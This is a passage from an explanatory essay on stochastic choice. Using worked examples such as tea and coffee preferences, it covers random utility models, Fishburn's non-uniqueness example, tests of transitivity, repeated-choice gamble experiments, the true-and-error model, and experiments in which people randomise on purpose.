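| tea only | 100 − 75 − 75 + 60 = 10% | tea last |

Now suppose coffee's share were 25% against tea and rose to 30% when cocoa was added. The ranking cocoa, coffee, tea would need a weight of 25% − 30%, or −5%, which is impossible. For three options, the conditions hold exactly when adding an option never raises another option's share.

With four options, random utility requires more than that an option's share never rises when others are added. Suppose tea gets 50% against coffee, 40% when cocoa is added, 40% when milk is added instead, and 20% when both are added. Tea's share never rises, but 50 − 40 − 40 + 20 is −10, and random utility requires it to be at least zero. Anyone who gives up tea when both are added must rank at least one of them above tea, and so would also give it up if only that one were added. Adding cocoa or milk alone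 lowers tea's share by 10 points, so adding both can lower it by at most 20 points, but here it falls by 30.

In 1978 the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if every option in every menu meets the Block–Marschak conditions, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. The conditions are therefore a complete test of the taste reading in its broadest form, provided that people who see different menus have the same distribution of rankings.

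That proviso often fails outside the laboratory. Suppose a café's app shows tea and coffee to 100 people, 80 of whom like tea best, and shows tea, coffee and cocoa to 100 others, 80 of whom like coffee best. Coffee's share rises from 20% to 80% when cocoa is added, even though everyone follows a fixed ranking. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) notes that a violation could mean either that people are not following rankings or that the menus were matched to their tastes. It proposes using data on how often each menu was shown, which many datasets already include, to put bounds on what people prefer even when the matching is unknown.

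### Two offices with the same frequencies

Falmagne's theorem guarantees that at least one distribution over rankings fits the choice frequencies, but there may be many. The economist Peter Fishburn gave an example with four options in 1998. Half of one population ranks them $abcd$ and half $badc$, while half of another ranks them $abdc$ and half $bacd$. Both populations produce the same choice frequencies. Here is the same example with two offices as the populations.

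| | Half the staff | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| **Office 1** | tea, coffee, cocoa, milk | coffee, tea, milk, cocoa |
| **Office 2** | tea, coffee, milk, cocoa | coffee, tea, cocoa, milk |

In both offices, half the people choose tea and half choose coffee whenever both are on the menu. If only one of them is available, everyone chooses it. If neither is, half choose cocoa and half choose milk. All 11 menus therefore give the same frequencies in both offices, even though tea drinkers prefer cocoa to milk in Office 1 and milk to cocoa in Office 2. If tea and coffee ran out and a manager used each person's usual drink to choose a substitute, the plan that suited everyone in Office 1 would give everyone in Office 2 the drink they like less.

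The same ambiguity applies to one person whose ranking changes from morning to morning. Because Mara makes only one choice each morning, her choices can never show whether she would also rather have cocoa than milk on the mornings when she wants tea. Asking her to rank all four drinks would show this.

Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, showed that two distributions over rankings give the same choice probabilities exactly when a finite sequence of swaps leads from one to the other. A swap starts with two rankings, each cut at a point where the same set of options lies below the cut. It exchanges the lower parts and moves equal weight from the old pair of rankings to the new pair. In Office 1, the cut comes after the first two drinks, and exchanging the lower parts, "cocoa, milk" and "milk, cocoa", produces Office 2. Caradonna and Turansick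 (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, extended the result to a wide range of other models, including some in which people are not fully rational and some in which they choose repeatedly over time.

Swapping the lower parts of two rankings doesn't change the choice probabilities, because these depend only on how often a given set of options ranks above a given option, and the swap changes none of those frequencies. With three options, every swap produces the same rankings it started with. The six percentages that the logit model gives for the rankings of tea, coffee and cocoa are therefore the only ones that fit the model's choice probabilities.

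As the number of options grows, the ambiguity gets much worse. Four options have 24 rankings, so a distribution over them has 23 free weights, but the choice probabilities from the 11 menus have only 17 free numbers. With ten options, there are about 3.6 million rankings and 4,097 free numbers. To get a unique answer, an analyst has to exclude most rankings in advance, and Chambers and Turansick (2024) proved that the fraction of rankings such a model can allow tends rapidly to zero as options are added.

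Theory sometimes justifies excluding some preference rankings. For choices between lotteries, *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) contrasts two cases. If people may rank lotteries in any way, a version of Fishburn's example applies, and different distributions of preferences can produce the same choice probabilities. If everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility, meaning the average utility of the prizes weighted by their probabilities, the choice probabilities determine the distribution of preferences uniquely. That uniqueness depends on the expected utility assumption.

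### Frequencies that rule a reading out

A cycle of two-to-one votes like the hiring committee's can distinguish between the readings. In a population version of the committee, a third of the people rank three options $ABC$, a third $BCA$ and a third $CAB$, so two-thirds prefer $A$ to $B$, two-thirds prefer $B$ to $C$ and two-thirds prefer $C$ to $A$.

No single ranking can produce this pattern if errors are symmetric, so that the better option still wins most comparisons. If the true ranking were $ABC$, $C$ would lose to $A$ most of the time, but it wins two times in three. Every other ranking also contradicts at least one of the three majorities, because a ranking cannot be circular. The general test is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if people choose $A$ over $B$ at least half the time and $B$ over $C$ at least half the time, they also choose $A$ over $C$ at least half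 the time. *Is Complexity the Problem* (2026) compares three families of models in which everyone shares one ranking and the errors depend on the pair in different ways. All three require at least weak stochastic transitivity.

The taste reading has a limit of its own. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, and must agree with at least one. In any mix of rankings, the three shares therefore add up to between 100% and 200%. This is the triangle inequality, usually written as

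$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) \ge P(A \text{ over } C)$$

for every way of labeling the options. Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, note that when people see three options only in pairs, it is the whole test. The cyclic population reaches exactly 200%, so it is the most extreme cycle that any mix of rankings can produce.

Shares generated by logit must pass a stricter test, which Luce called the product rule. Multiplying the three shares around the cycle must give the same number in either direction. The cyclic population fails this test because its products are 8/27 and 1/27. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extended the rule to menus of any size. The table shows the results of the three tests for some invented shares.

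| $A$ over $B$ | $B$ over $C$ | $C$ over $A$ | Logit | One ranking, symmetric errors | Some mix of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 25% | fits | fits | fits |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | fits | fits |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | fails | fails | fits |
| 95% | 95% | 45% | fails | fits | fails |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | fails | fails | fails |

The second row could come from someone who ranks the options $ABC$ and gets 40% of all comparisons wrong, however far apart the options are. The fourth row could come from someone with the same ranking who rarely confuses $A$ with $B$ or $B$ with $C$ but can hardly tell $A$ from $C$. This pattern of mistakes is odd but possible, and no mix of rankings produces it. So neither reading allows every pattern that the other allows.

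These tests are weaker in practice than the table suggests. A cycle in a crowd's choices rules out a single shared ranking, but it does not show that the individuals are free of error. If each person in the cyclic population got one comparison in ten wrong, the majority share in each of the three comparisons would fall from 66.7% to 63.3%. A population that never errs would produce the same shares if 90% of its members were spread evenly over the three cyclic rankings and 10% evenly over the reverse of those rankings.

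The error reading can also fit a cycle if errors need not be symmetric, since a bias like the one toward the urn by the door could make people who all rank the options $ABC$ choose $C$ over $A$ two times in three. The same problem arises when preferences are themselves cyclic. According to *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023), choice probabilities generated with one assumed error term may also come from a different one, so whether we judge the underlying preferences to be transitive depends on our assumptions about the errors.

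### What a logit fit leaves open

If a logit model fits every menu perfectly, the frequencies cannot come from the cyclic population or from Debreu's listener who picks a composer first. But logit probabilities always satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the Block–Marschak conditions, so neither test can distinguish taste from error. Each option's probability in each menu is the same whether the Gumbel terms represent passing moods or slips.

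The fit does not show that the random terms are independent, either. Suppose four drinks have equal systematic utilities, so that logit gives each of the 24 rankings a weight of 1/24. Moving all the weight from the two rankings in Office 1 to the two in Office 2 leaves every choice probability unchanged, but people who like tea better than coffee are now more likely to like milk better than cocoa. Yellott's theorem still holds, because it compares only models with independent terms.

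Logit probabilities also come out of models that do not start from a random utility, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm mention two. In the standard drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it favors one of them by a set amount. In rational inattention models, learning about the options takes effort, so people choose with incomplete information. Both are closer to the error reading than to the taste reading, since the person could have chosen better with more evidence.

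Some of the people behind a set of choice frequencies may have no ranking at all. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) describes a population choosing dinner. Half rank chicken first, then steak, then frogs' legs, and the other half rank steak first, then chicken, then frogs' legs. Chicken and steak each get half the orders on every menu that has both, and nobody orders frogs' legs unless there is nothing else. In a second population, half the diners order chicken when the menu is chicken and steak, but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also on it. The other half do the opposite. No ranking fits the choices of any diner in the second population, but the totals on every menu are the same as in the first.

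A small change in the frequencies can rule out a population in which nobody follows a ranking. If the original split is 51 to 49, at least 2% of the diners must be following one. But Caliari and Petri prove that under logit, whatever the utilities, some positive fraction of the population could be choosing in ways that no ranking explains. It is unclear what we can learn from the frequencies about those people's welfare, since what they seem to want depends on what else is on the menu.

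Following these diners from one meal to the next would reveal the pattern. Everyone who sees chicken and steak twice orders the same dish both times, while everyone who sees chicken and steak and then the longer menu switches. Changing preferences cannot explain this if the changes do not depend on which menu comes next. Kashaev and colleagues developed a general test of this kind, which allows each person a new ranking at every choice. They applied it to 2,135 people who compared pairs of lotteries in an online experiment. About 8% made choices that no fixed ranking could explain, but the test did not reject the model with changing rankings. That model also covers people whose preferences stay the same but who misjudge the options afresh each time, so even data on repeated choices by the same people did not distinguish changes in taste from errors of judgment.

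## Laboratory experiments that repeat the same choice

The simplest way to follow one person over time is to give her the same two options again. Experimenters have done this since the 1940s, usually with gambles for small sums of money, because they can repeat a gamble exactly and know its prizes and odds.

### How often people change their answers

In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee had ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen bet on poker dice. Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The experimenters showed a hand of five dice and named a prize. A subject could refuse the bet or roll five dice himself, winning the prize if he beat the hand and losing 5 cents if he didn't. Mosteller and Nogee kept the odds fixed and varied the prize to find the amount at which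 the subject accepted the bet half the time.

They treated a subject who accepted a bet half the time as indifferent to it, an idea they took from Thurstone, and used these points of indifference to measure the utility of money. If losing 5 cents has a utility of −1 and refusing the bet has a utility of 0, a subject who is indifferent to risking 5 cents for a one-in-six chance of a prize must value the prize at 5, because 1/6 × 5 balances 5/6 × 1. This gave them a utility curve for every subject except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. They concluded that people are "not so consistent about preference and indifference as Von Neumann and Morgenstern postulated" in the founding statement of expected utility theory. Their method uses this inconsistency but doesn't explain whether, for example, a subject who accepts a bet half the time feels lucky on those occasions or can't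 tell whether the bet is worth taking.

In *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, Camerer (1989) gave MBA students at the Wharton School 13 choices between pairs of gambles, one pair to a page, with one of the 13 repeating an earlier pair. Of 348 students, 31.6% changed their answer on the repeated pair. About half of the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money, and they were no more consistent than the others. Camerer called this reversal rate "distressingly close" to the 50% that flipping a coin would produce, though he noted that it resembled other results, such as the 26.5% that Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had found.

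A person who picks one of two gambles with probability $p$, independently each time, gives different answers on two trials with probability $2p(1-p)$. Mara, who takes tea on 75% of mornings, would choose different drinks on two randomly chosen mornings 37.5% of the time. Camerer's switching rate of 31.6% fits a group in which everyone picks their usual gamble 80% of the time. It also fits a group in which 63% of the students are indifferent and flip a coin, while the other 37% never change their minds. Camerer did not let students say they were indifferent, so he counted switches between equally good gambles as unreliability, along with real mistakes.

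Hey and Orme (1994) repeated far more choices, asking 100 pairwise questions on two occasions. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six common assumptions about choice errors. Two held up, one for pooled data and one for individuals, but every assumption about how people differ failed. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, lists both experiments among those that found substantial switching, even when people answered the same question again only a few minutes later.

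People reverse their answers to survey questions as well as their choices between gambles. The marketing news site PPC Land reports on a Harvard study that asked people the same question twice, with a few unrelated questions in between. About 23% of the answers changed. Nothing relevant had happened in the meantime, so most of these people probably had not changed their opinion. Many may have had no settled opinion to report.

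### Dominated gambles

Economists have two main ways of adding randomness to a theory of risky choice. The additive error model, or Fechner model, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, applies the error reading to gambles by adding a random disturbance to the difference in value between them. The random preference model of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden applies the taste reading to gambles, using Block and Marschak's changing ranking. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes both, along with a simpler model by David Harless and Camerer in which everyone has the same fixed chance of picking the worse gamble in any pair.

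The two main models make sharply different predictions about choices in which one gamble dominates the other. For example, a 55% chance of $10 dominates a 50% chance of $10 because it offers the same prize with a higher probability. Anyone who wants more money prefers it, whatever they think of risk. In the random preference model, every ranking that a person might draw therefore ranks the 55% gamble higher, so she never chooses the other one.

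The additive error model responds only to the size of the gap in value. Let the utility of money be its dollar amount and let the error follow the logit formula with a scale of one. The gambles are worth 5.5 and 5, a gap of 0.5, and the formula gives the worse gamble a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.5}} \approx 38\%.$$

The model predicts the same 38% for any other pair with a gap of 0.5, including pairs that take real thought to compare.

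Bhatia and Loomes (2017) summarize the evidence on dominance in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*. People sometimes choose an obviously dominated gamble, which the random preference model rules out, but much less often than additive error alone would predict.

Loomes and Sugden tested the models in 1998 using predictions that hold whatever theory of risk a person follows. Braga reports that the data contradicted the additive error, random preference and constant-error models, each taken on its own. A mixture of random preference and a small constant chance of a slip seemed compatible with the data. In 2002 Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Sugden fitted several versions of the models to the same choices. Adding a constant chance of a slip improved the additive error model, but random preference with the same addition fitted best.

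The result counts against only one account of error, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears for the taste reading with a few mistakes added. If people make more mistakes when a comparison is difficult, they will rarely get an obvious one wrong but will still switch often between two complicated gambles that are about equally good, which also fits the data on dominance. A dominated choice is also not always a mistake. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found in *Stable Randomization* that a sizable fraction of people vary their answers across twenty simultaneous copies of a question even when one option dominates.

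The way choices change with practice is some evidence that the variation comes from mistakes. Braga notes that the violations of expected utility in Loomes and Sugden's data appeared to subside as the experiment went on. Wilcox cites several experiments in which people chose safer gambles more often with repetition, which he thinks probably reflects a small decrease in randomness. People should make fewer mistakes as they learn a task, but there is no obvious reason for their tastes to become more stable within an hour or so. The shift toward safer gambles could still be a change in taste if people grow more cautious during the experiment.

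### The dispute over transitivity

Reversals also make it harder to tell whether one person's preferences can go in a circle. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to produce such circles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later one offered a prize 25 cents smaller with a probability 1/24 higher, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The difference in probability between neighboring gambles is easy to ignore, so a person may choose the one with the bigger prize. The difference between the first and the last is obvious, so she may choose the one with the better odds. She would then prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but the fifth to the first.

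Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of this pattern and had them choose between the options in every pair 20 times. Several violated weak stochastic transitivity in the direction he expected, and for decades researchers treated the result as evidence of intransitive preference.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this in 2011 with new data from 18 people. A mix of transitive rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity, as in the cyclic population, so they tested the broader claim that each answer comes from a transitive ranking drawn at random. They concluded that people's choices were consistent with it. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), Ok and Tserenjigmid pooled Tversky's data with the newer data, 26 people in all. Four people's choices violated weak stochastic transitivity but still fitted a random utility model.

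Whether those four people are rational is a separate question. Ok and Tserenjigmid compare them to a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to speak as a committed Republican or a committed socialist. Each speech follows a consistent ideology, and a random utility model describes the politician perfectly, but most of us would call the politician inconsistent. So if we interpret varying choices as varying tastes, a person's preferences can be transitive on each occasion while what the person wants remains unclear.

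The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but he objected to the method, which treats one person's answers to repeated questions as independent draws from an unchanging distribution. This assumption can hide circular preferences. Suppose that a woman prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$ in half of her sessions, and the reverse of all three in the other half. Her preferences are circular in every session, but over all sessions she chooses each option half the time in every pair, as someone with randomly drawn transitive rankings could. To detect the circle, the experimenter has to look at which answers she gives in the same session.

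### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person has a true preference in each pair, which may or may not be transitive, and that she reports the wrong one with some probability $e$. Each pair can have its own error rate. If she answers a question twice and her preference stays the same, her answers differ when she gets exactly one of them wrong. She can be right and then wrong, or wrong and then right, so the probability of a switch is

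$$e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e).$$

If people switch 20% of the time, then $2e(1-e) = 0.2$, and solving for $e$ gives $(1-\sqrt{0.6})/2$, or about 11%. (The other solution, 89%, would mean people usually report the opposite of what they prefer.) The switching rate is almost twice the error rate because people have two chances to make a mistake. The same calculation converts the reversal rates above into error rates, if everyone's preferences are stable and all the questions in a group are equally hard.

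| Repeated questions | Answers that changed | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer, repeat immediately after the original | 13.3% | 7% |
| Camerer, repeat after at most three other pairs | 24.1% | 14% |
| Starmer and Sugden | 26.5% | 16% |
| Camerer, all repeats | 31.6% | 20% |
| Survey questions | 23% | 13% |

The model can also separate errors from disagreement. Suppose 100 people answer the same question twice. Sixty choose $A$ both times, 20 choose $B$ both times and 20 switch. The switches give an error rate of 11%. If a share $q$ of the people truly prefer $A$, the share choosing $A$ twice should be

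$$q(1-e)^2 + (1-q)e^2,$$

because some of them may prefer $B$ and make two mistakes. Setting this equal to 60% gives a $q$ of about 76%. The raw share of answers for $A$ was only 70%, since random errors pull every share toward one half.

The model can distinguish circular preferences from mistakes because mistakes seldom repeat in the same pattern. Take someone who ranks three options $ABC$ and has an error rate of 11% in each pair. In a single round of three questions, her choices form a circle about 10% of the time, nearly always because she got only the question about $A$ and $C$ wrong. The chance that two rounds produce the same circle is less than 1%. Someone with truly circular preferences and the same error rate would repeat her circle about half the time, since that requires six answers without a mistake. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) ran such a test, found that few people repeated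 an intransitive pattern, and concluded that the data were consistent with everyone being transitive.

The estimated error rate assumes that preferences don't change between the two questions. If Mara never makes a mistake but ranks coffee above tea on a random 11% of mornings, she too will switch 20% of the time, and the formula will wrongly give an error rate of 11%. To separate errors from changes in preference, Birnbaum asks each question at least twice in one session and repeats the whole set in later sessions. Switches within a session then measure error, and any extra switching between sessions shows that preferences changed.

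Camerer's data show how fragile that division can be. Taking the 13.3% for immediate repeats as pure error, the overall 31.6% would require about a quarter of the students to have changed their preferences while they filled in a 13-page questionnaire. Camerer offers a better explanation, which is that students forgot their first answers when more pages came in between. Students who remember an answer may repeat it even if it was a mistake, so immediate repeats understate the error rate. (Only 30 students had an immediate repeat, so the 13.3% rests on four reversals.)

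One of Camerer's other results fits poorly with the error reading. He told 80 students which of their gamble pairs they would play for money, then let them change their choice before playing. If 20% of choices were errors, about 16 students would have chosen the gamble they liked less, but only two changed their choice. The others may have liked what they chose or been reluctant to reverse a decision, and Camerer ran the test for a different purpose.

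### How noise can look like a preference

Randomness also distorts the preferences that experimenters infer from the most common choice. Bhatia and Loomes work through a choice between $5 for sure and a coin toss for $10 or nothing. Let the utility of $x$ dollars be $x^\alpha$. A person prefers the sure $5 if $\alpha$ is below 1 and the coin toss if it is above 1. Suppose $\alpha$ varies from one occasion to the next, with all values between 0.4 and 1.4 equally likely. She then prefers the sure $5 on 60% of occasions, and would choose it that often if she made no errors.

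Suppose she also makes logit errors with a scale of one. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, the sure $5 has only 0.65 more utility than the coin toss, and she mistakenly takes the coin toss 34% of the time. When $\alpha$ is 1.4, the coin toss has 3 more, and she mistakenly takes the $5 only 5% of the time. Errors therefore reverse her preference for the $5 much more often than her preference for the coin toss, and over all occasions she takes the coin toss slightly more than half the time. An observer would call her mildly risk seeking, although she is usually risk averse.

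The same effect can reverse a comparison between people. In another of Bhatia and Loomes's examples, a man takes the coin toss 53% of the time and a woman 47%, but the man is more risk averse, because his preferences fluctuate and hers don't. They also simulated choices by people whose $\alpha$ fluctuated, and fitted a model that allowed only for response errors. In the fitted model, simulated people who were risk neutral on average looked risk averse.

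Because choices are noisy, researchers have reopened an argument about expected utility theory. In one version of the Allais paradox, called the common ratio effect, people choose between $8 for sure and an 80% chance of $10, and then between a 25% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $10. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. But many people take the sure $8 in the first pair and the chance of $10 in the second.

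Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, show that the meaning of this pattern depends on the source of the randomness. Suppose a person takes the sure $8 in 70% of her choices. If she follows a fixed expected utility ranking with additive errors, dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four, while the errors stay the same size. Her log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.21, and she takes the $8 gamble in the second pair only 55% of the time. Errors alone cause this drop, even though it looks like a violation of expected utility. If instead her utility of money changes from moment to moment and she makes no errors, each momentary utility ranks both pairs the same way, so the share should stay at 70%, and a drop to 55% would refute expected utility.

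Christina McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that experimenters should avoid this bias by asking people to state values for the gambles, and their experiments with stated values found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that under additive errors almost any pattern of average stated values is compatible with expected utility. They recommend checking whether the majority choice flips between the two pairs, because symmetric errors of this kind can push 70% down toward 50% but not below it. An earlier survey counted 78% of 143 studies as consistent with the common ratio effect, but on this stricter test 41% show it and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data both rates are 10%, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute partly to the choice of prizes and probabilities.

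Even a flipped majority does not quite prove that a person misweights probabilities on average. Bhatia and Loomes describe someone whose weighting is correct on average but fluctuates, and who also makes response errors. Her majority choice can flip between the two pairs. In their example, though, both majorities are within three percentage points of 50%, so a large flip would be hard to explain this way.

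### Mistakes that repeat

Repeating a choice reveals a mistake only if the person doesn't make it both times. Experiments on perception avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right answer. Duffy and Smith (2025), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, use judgments of length to study stochastic choice. When the task is to pick the longest line, the experimenter can measure the lines to tell which choices are wrong. Differences in taste play no part, so any variation in the answers is error.

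Errors of judgment alone can produce a smooth curve. People nearly always pick the longer of two lines when the difference is large, and they do little better than chance when it is tiny. Mosteller and Nogee's method relies on a similar curve for bets, in which a subject moves from always refusing to always accepting as the prize grows. An observer therefore can't tell from a smooth curve whether people are misjudging a bet or changing their minds about it.

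Measuring with a ruler also reveals consistent mistakes. If an optical illusion makes the shorter of two lines look longer, a person may choose it every time. She never switches, so the true-and-error model would give her an error rate of zero and record the shorter line as her preference. The same could happen if she misread a gamble's odds the same way on every page, but no similar measurement would reveal that mistake.

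More repetitions wouldn't remove that problem, and experiments seldom have enough of them even for simpler purposes. Wilcox simulated people whose preferences were completely stable, gave them 100 choices each and used the preferences estimated from those choices to predict 50 new ones. The true choice probabilities would have explained 60% to 70% of the differences between people in how often they chose the safer gamble. The fitted models explained barely 10%, even though Wilcox fitted the same model that had generated the choices. Counting how often each person had chosen the safer gamble in the first 100 choices gave better predictions.

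## Experiments in which people randomise on purpose

The taste reading and the error reading both treat variation as unintentional, the result of a shift in the chooser's ranking or a mistake. But people can also vary their choices on purpose. If Mara has coffee every Friday because she would tire of tea, she has made no mistake, and her tastes are the same on Friday as on Thursday. She gets the variety she wants because she drinks every cup. More surprisingly, economists have found in laboratory experiments that people vary their answers to a repeated question even when only one of the answers will count.

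### A fixed ranking that favors a mixture

In 1985 the economist Mark Machina pointed out that someone might randomise on purpose while following a single, unchanging ranking of lotteries. Under expected utility, a coin flip between two lotteries is worth the average of the two, so it can never be better than both. Some other rankings, which economists call convex, can place the coin flip above both lotteries.

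Suppose a person gives every prize two scores. The first mostly rewards getting something, and the second mostly rewards getting a lot.

| Prize | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| $10 | 6 | 4 |
| $20 | 7 | 11 |

She averages each score over a gamble's possible prizes and multiplies the two averages. A sure $10 is worth 6 × 4 = 24. A coin toss for $20 or nothing has averages of 4 and 6, so it is also worth 24. If she flips a second coin to choose between the sure $10 and the toss, the averages are 5 and 5 and the product is 25, so she prefers this mixture to either option alone. If an experimenter asks her the question twice and pays her for one answer picked at random, she can get the mixture by choosing each option once.

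She would mix unevenly if one option were a little better. If the sure amount had scores of 6.2 and 4.1, her best mixture would give it a 67% chance. An observer who fitted a logit model to that 67% would report a utility gap of 0.7 and a random term, although her choices all follow a single ranking.

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) turned Machina's idea into a general model. The chooser picks the mixture she ranks highest among all mixtures of the options on the menu. She cares only about the final chances of each prize, and she always prefers better chances of more money.

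The model can break a rule that every random utility model obeys, which is that adding an option never raises another option's share. Suppose the woman above chooses between the coin toss and a third gamble, which pays $20 with a 33% chance, $10 with a 33% chance and otherwise nothing. The third gamble is close to a mixture of the toss and the sure $10, with slightly worse odds. It is worth about 24.5, and she always takes it over the toss. If the sure $10 is added, she can make a better mixture herself, so she drops the third gamble and takes the sure $10 and the toss half the time each. This raises the toss's share from zero to 50%. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone who fits their model breaks the rule on some menu, unless she randomizes only between options she ranks equally.

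### Telling people that the question will repeat

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the same choices between gambles in two ways. In the first part, the repetitions were far apart and came without warning. In a later part, each question appeared three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. The students were paid for one round, drawn at random from both parts.

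Agranov and Ortoleva reasoned that a student's mood and information hardly change in the few seconds between consecutive copies of a question, so changing tastes and errors of judgment should produce varying answers only when the copies are far apart. But 71% of the students varied their answers to at least one question when the copies came in a row, compared with 90% when the copies were far apart. Agranov and Ortoleva classified 61% of the students as varying their answers in both parts, 23% as varying them only when the copies were far apart, and 6% as never varying them.

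Almost all the variation came from questions in which neither option was obviously better. One of these was a choice between an even chance of $0.50 or $4.50 and a gamble that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. When it appeared three times in a row, 45% of the students varied their answers. No student varied their answers to a question in which one option paid more whatever happened.

In one repetition of each question in the first part, the students could pay 5 cents to have the computer flip a coin to choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who follows expected utility at the moment of choice would never pay, however much her utility changes from one moment to the next, because the flip is never better than the gamble she prefers at that moment. Someone who makes mistakes might pay for the flip, perhaps to avoid having to decide.

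The students' explanations also suggest intention. Of the 52 who varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row, and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 said they had done it on purpose, six said they had changed their minds and one said they were indifferent. But inferring intention from behavior alone requires assuming that nothing changes between consecutive copies of a question. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a model with a new random draw for every copy would fit their data.

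### Hedging, boredom and the experimenter's wishes

If an experiment pays for every answer, people have a reason to vary their answers to spread risk, as investors do by holding several stocks. Paying for only one round removes that reason, but people may not realise this. Most of the students who varied on purpose mentioned hedging or diversification, and one wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." When only one round is paid, varying her answers can change the spread of her possible winnings, but it can't give her a better chance of the top prize than always choosing the gamble most likely to pay it.

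The twenty-copy experiments of Agranov and colleagues address this directly. Some of their questions offered a bet that paid $25 if a numbered ball between 1 and 15 came out of a cage of 20, and $5 otherwise. The alternative paid $25 on balls 16 to 20. Someone who takes the better bet in 15 of the 20 copies wins $25 with a probability of

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 62.5\%,$$

compared with 75% if she always takes it. Nearly 70% of the 84 participants mixed in at least one question of this kind. In a second version of the experiment, one draw settled all twenty copies, so there were no separate draws to spread bets over, and people mixed just as much. In a third version, people made one choice at a time and learned whether it was the paid one before going on. The share who mixed in these questions then fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40%, and it stayed there when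 the same people went back to answering all twenty at once.

So some people mix on purpose but are mistaken by their own standards, since they stop once they consider each choice separately. The error interpretation fits them, although the error is in their plan, not its execution. The other 40% are hard to reconcile with Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, which never allows a mixture that lowers the chance of the bigger prize. One reason they differ from Agranov and Ortoleva's students may be that the worse bet wins on balls that the better one misses, so taking both can feel like covering more of the balls in the cage.

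Considering one copy of the question at a time had shown mixing to be a mistake elsewhere, but it made no difference when the choice was between a risky bet and a sure $15, where mixing costs little on average. Mixing also seems to be a lasting trait. Agranov and colleagues compared these two kinds of question with games against past players whose moves were known and games against other people in the room, and found that 52% of participants mixed in all four settings and 17% in none.

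Boredom is another possible explanation, since three identical questions in a row are dull, but bored people should also vary their answers to easy questions, which hardly happened. They could still be relieving boredom only when two gambles are about equally good. That is less plausible in a separate test, where Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 students at the California Institute of Technology just one question, three times, with prizes of up to $45. Half of them varied their answers. In the same format, 34% of 47 students varied their answers when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 did when dividing money between themselves and two others.

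Participants may also guess that the experimenter wants to see variation, especially after an announcement that questions will repeat. Agranov and colleagues tested this online with instructions strongly hinting that the researchers wanted people not to mix. The share who mixed stayed the same.

### University applications

Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found evidence of deliberate randomisation outside the laboratory, in German university admissions. Applicants to medical schools had to submit several rankings of the universities at the same time, although only one of the rankings would matter. An applicant with a settled ranking had no strategic reason to submit different ones, but 14% submitted rankings that contradicted one another. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that a survey of applicants suggests they did this intentionally. One explanation Dwenger and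 her coauthors give is that people let a lottery decide to avoid responsibility for a choice they may regret.

The applicants faced far higher stakes than in any laboratory, and none were bored or trying to please an experimenter. Still, 86% submitted consistent rankings, and some of the rest may have misunderstood the forms. In the same researchers' classroom experiments, 28% of participants chose inconsistently when a choice was repeated, and in a separate experiment 53% chose an explicit option to randomize.

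### How much of the variation is deliberate

People who sometimes mix on purpose may still change their answers for other reasons most of the time. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people choose to randomize when an experiment makes the option obvious. But they attribute ordinary reversals, where the copies of a question are far apart and nobody mentions them, to noise, which matters most when two options are close in value. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the expected values of the two gambles differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. The hard questions were therefore also the close ones, although Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that closeness could not account for their results.

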